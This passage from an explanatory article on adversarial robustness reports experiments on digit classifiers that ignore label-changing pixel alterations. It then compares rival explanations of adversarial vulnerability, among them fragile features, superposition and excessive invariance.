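| A few pixels, about 26 on average | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

A limit of 0.3 was standard in robustness tests on these digits, so the tests scored networks as correct for keeping their answer on some images where people saw a different digit.

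Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often classifiers agreed with people on the automatic alterations that had changed people's answers. The last two classifiers in this table are the ones by Schott and colleagues that recognise a digit by trying to reproduce it:

| Classifier | A few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, l-infinity limit of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
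| Adversarially trained, l2 limit of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Digit-reproducing | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Digit-reproducing, pixels made black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did. The percentages in the middle column are rough because only about 20 images had changed people's answers. Some alterations were also larger than the defence was designed to resist. But the pattern held in a more controlled comparison, where networks trained against larger pixel changes agreed with people less often.

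One classifier was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic alterations of that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 alterations made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change within the limit alters the correct label.

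These results reverse the claim that adversarial examples come from missing invariance. Here the classifiers fail because they are invariant to changes that turn one digit into another, and more invariance of that kind makes them worse. The results don't count against viewpoint or lighting invariance, because turning a mug or moving a lamp doesn't change what the object is. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made networks agree with people more often. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that these additions discourage reliance on accidental clues, such as the number of bright pixels, which happens to help identify 8s in this dataset. But networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

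### Comparing the predictions

The accounts lead to different expectations about adding viewpoint and lighting invariance:

| Main cause of vulnerability | Expected effect on small pixel attacks |
|---|---|
| Missing 3D invariance | Large improvement |
| Many small effects | Almost none |
| Fragile features | Small improvement, from losing patterns tied to one view |
| Superposition | Depends on whether features overlap less |
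| Excessive invariance | None, and possibly harm if the network ignores too much |

Several findings favour the other explanations over missing 3D invariance. Logistic regression on 3s and 7s was vulnerable, as were the networks trained on lists of evidence, though neither task involved 3D objects. Networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on rotations and shifts still had zero accuracy under pixel attacks, though these transformations were only 2D. Missing 3D invariance also gives no reason why tiny alterations should teach a new network to recognise real cats, as they did in the relabelling experiment. Missing viewpoint invariance better explains errors caused by moving the camera, which are a different kind of failure.

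Other findings don't distinguish between the rival explanations. All three accounts of small changes explain why random noise does much less harm than an attack, and why attacks transfer between networks. Even the relabelling result fits more than one of them. If two linear classifiers learn from similar data, an attack on one contains the signs of its weights, which the other can learn from. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition also explains the result, because an attack activates mixtures of features that are useful on ordinary images.

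These accounts can be true together. Photographs may contain many weak clues, which a network packs into overlapping directions and adds up almost linearly. The same network may ignore other evidence, such as the shape of a digit when a single pixel reveals the answer. But no account depends on all the others. The problem Tsipras and colleagues studied produces fragile classifiers without superposition, since one neuron can average all the weak pixels. In the four-class example, superposition causes the failure even though every input is real evidence for its class.

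Researchers still disagree about the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it mainly to the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. If the main cause is overlap between stored features, a network with room to store every feature separately should resist small changes. The extra room shouldn't help much if the cause is fragile patterns in the photographs.
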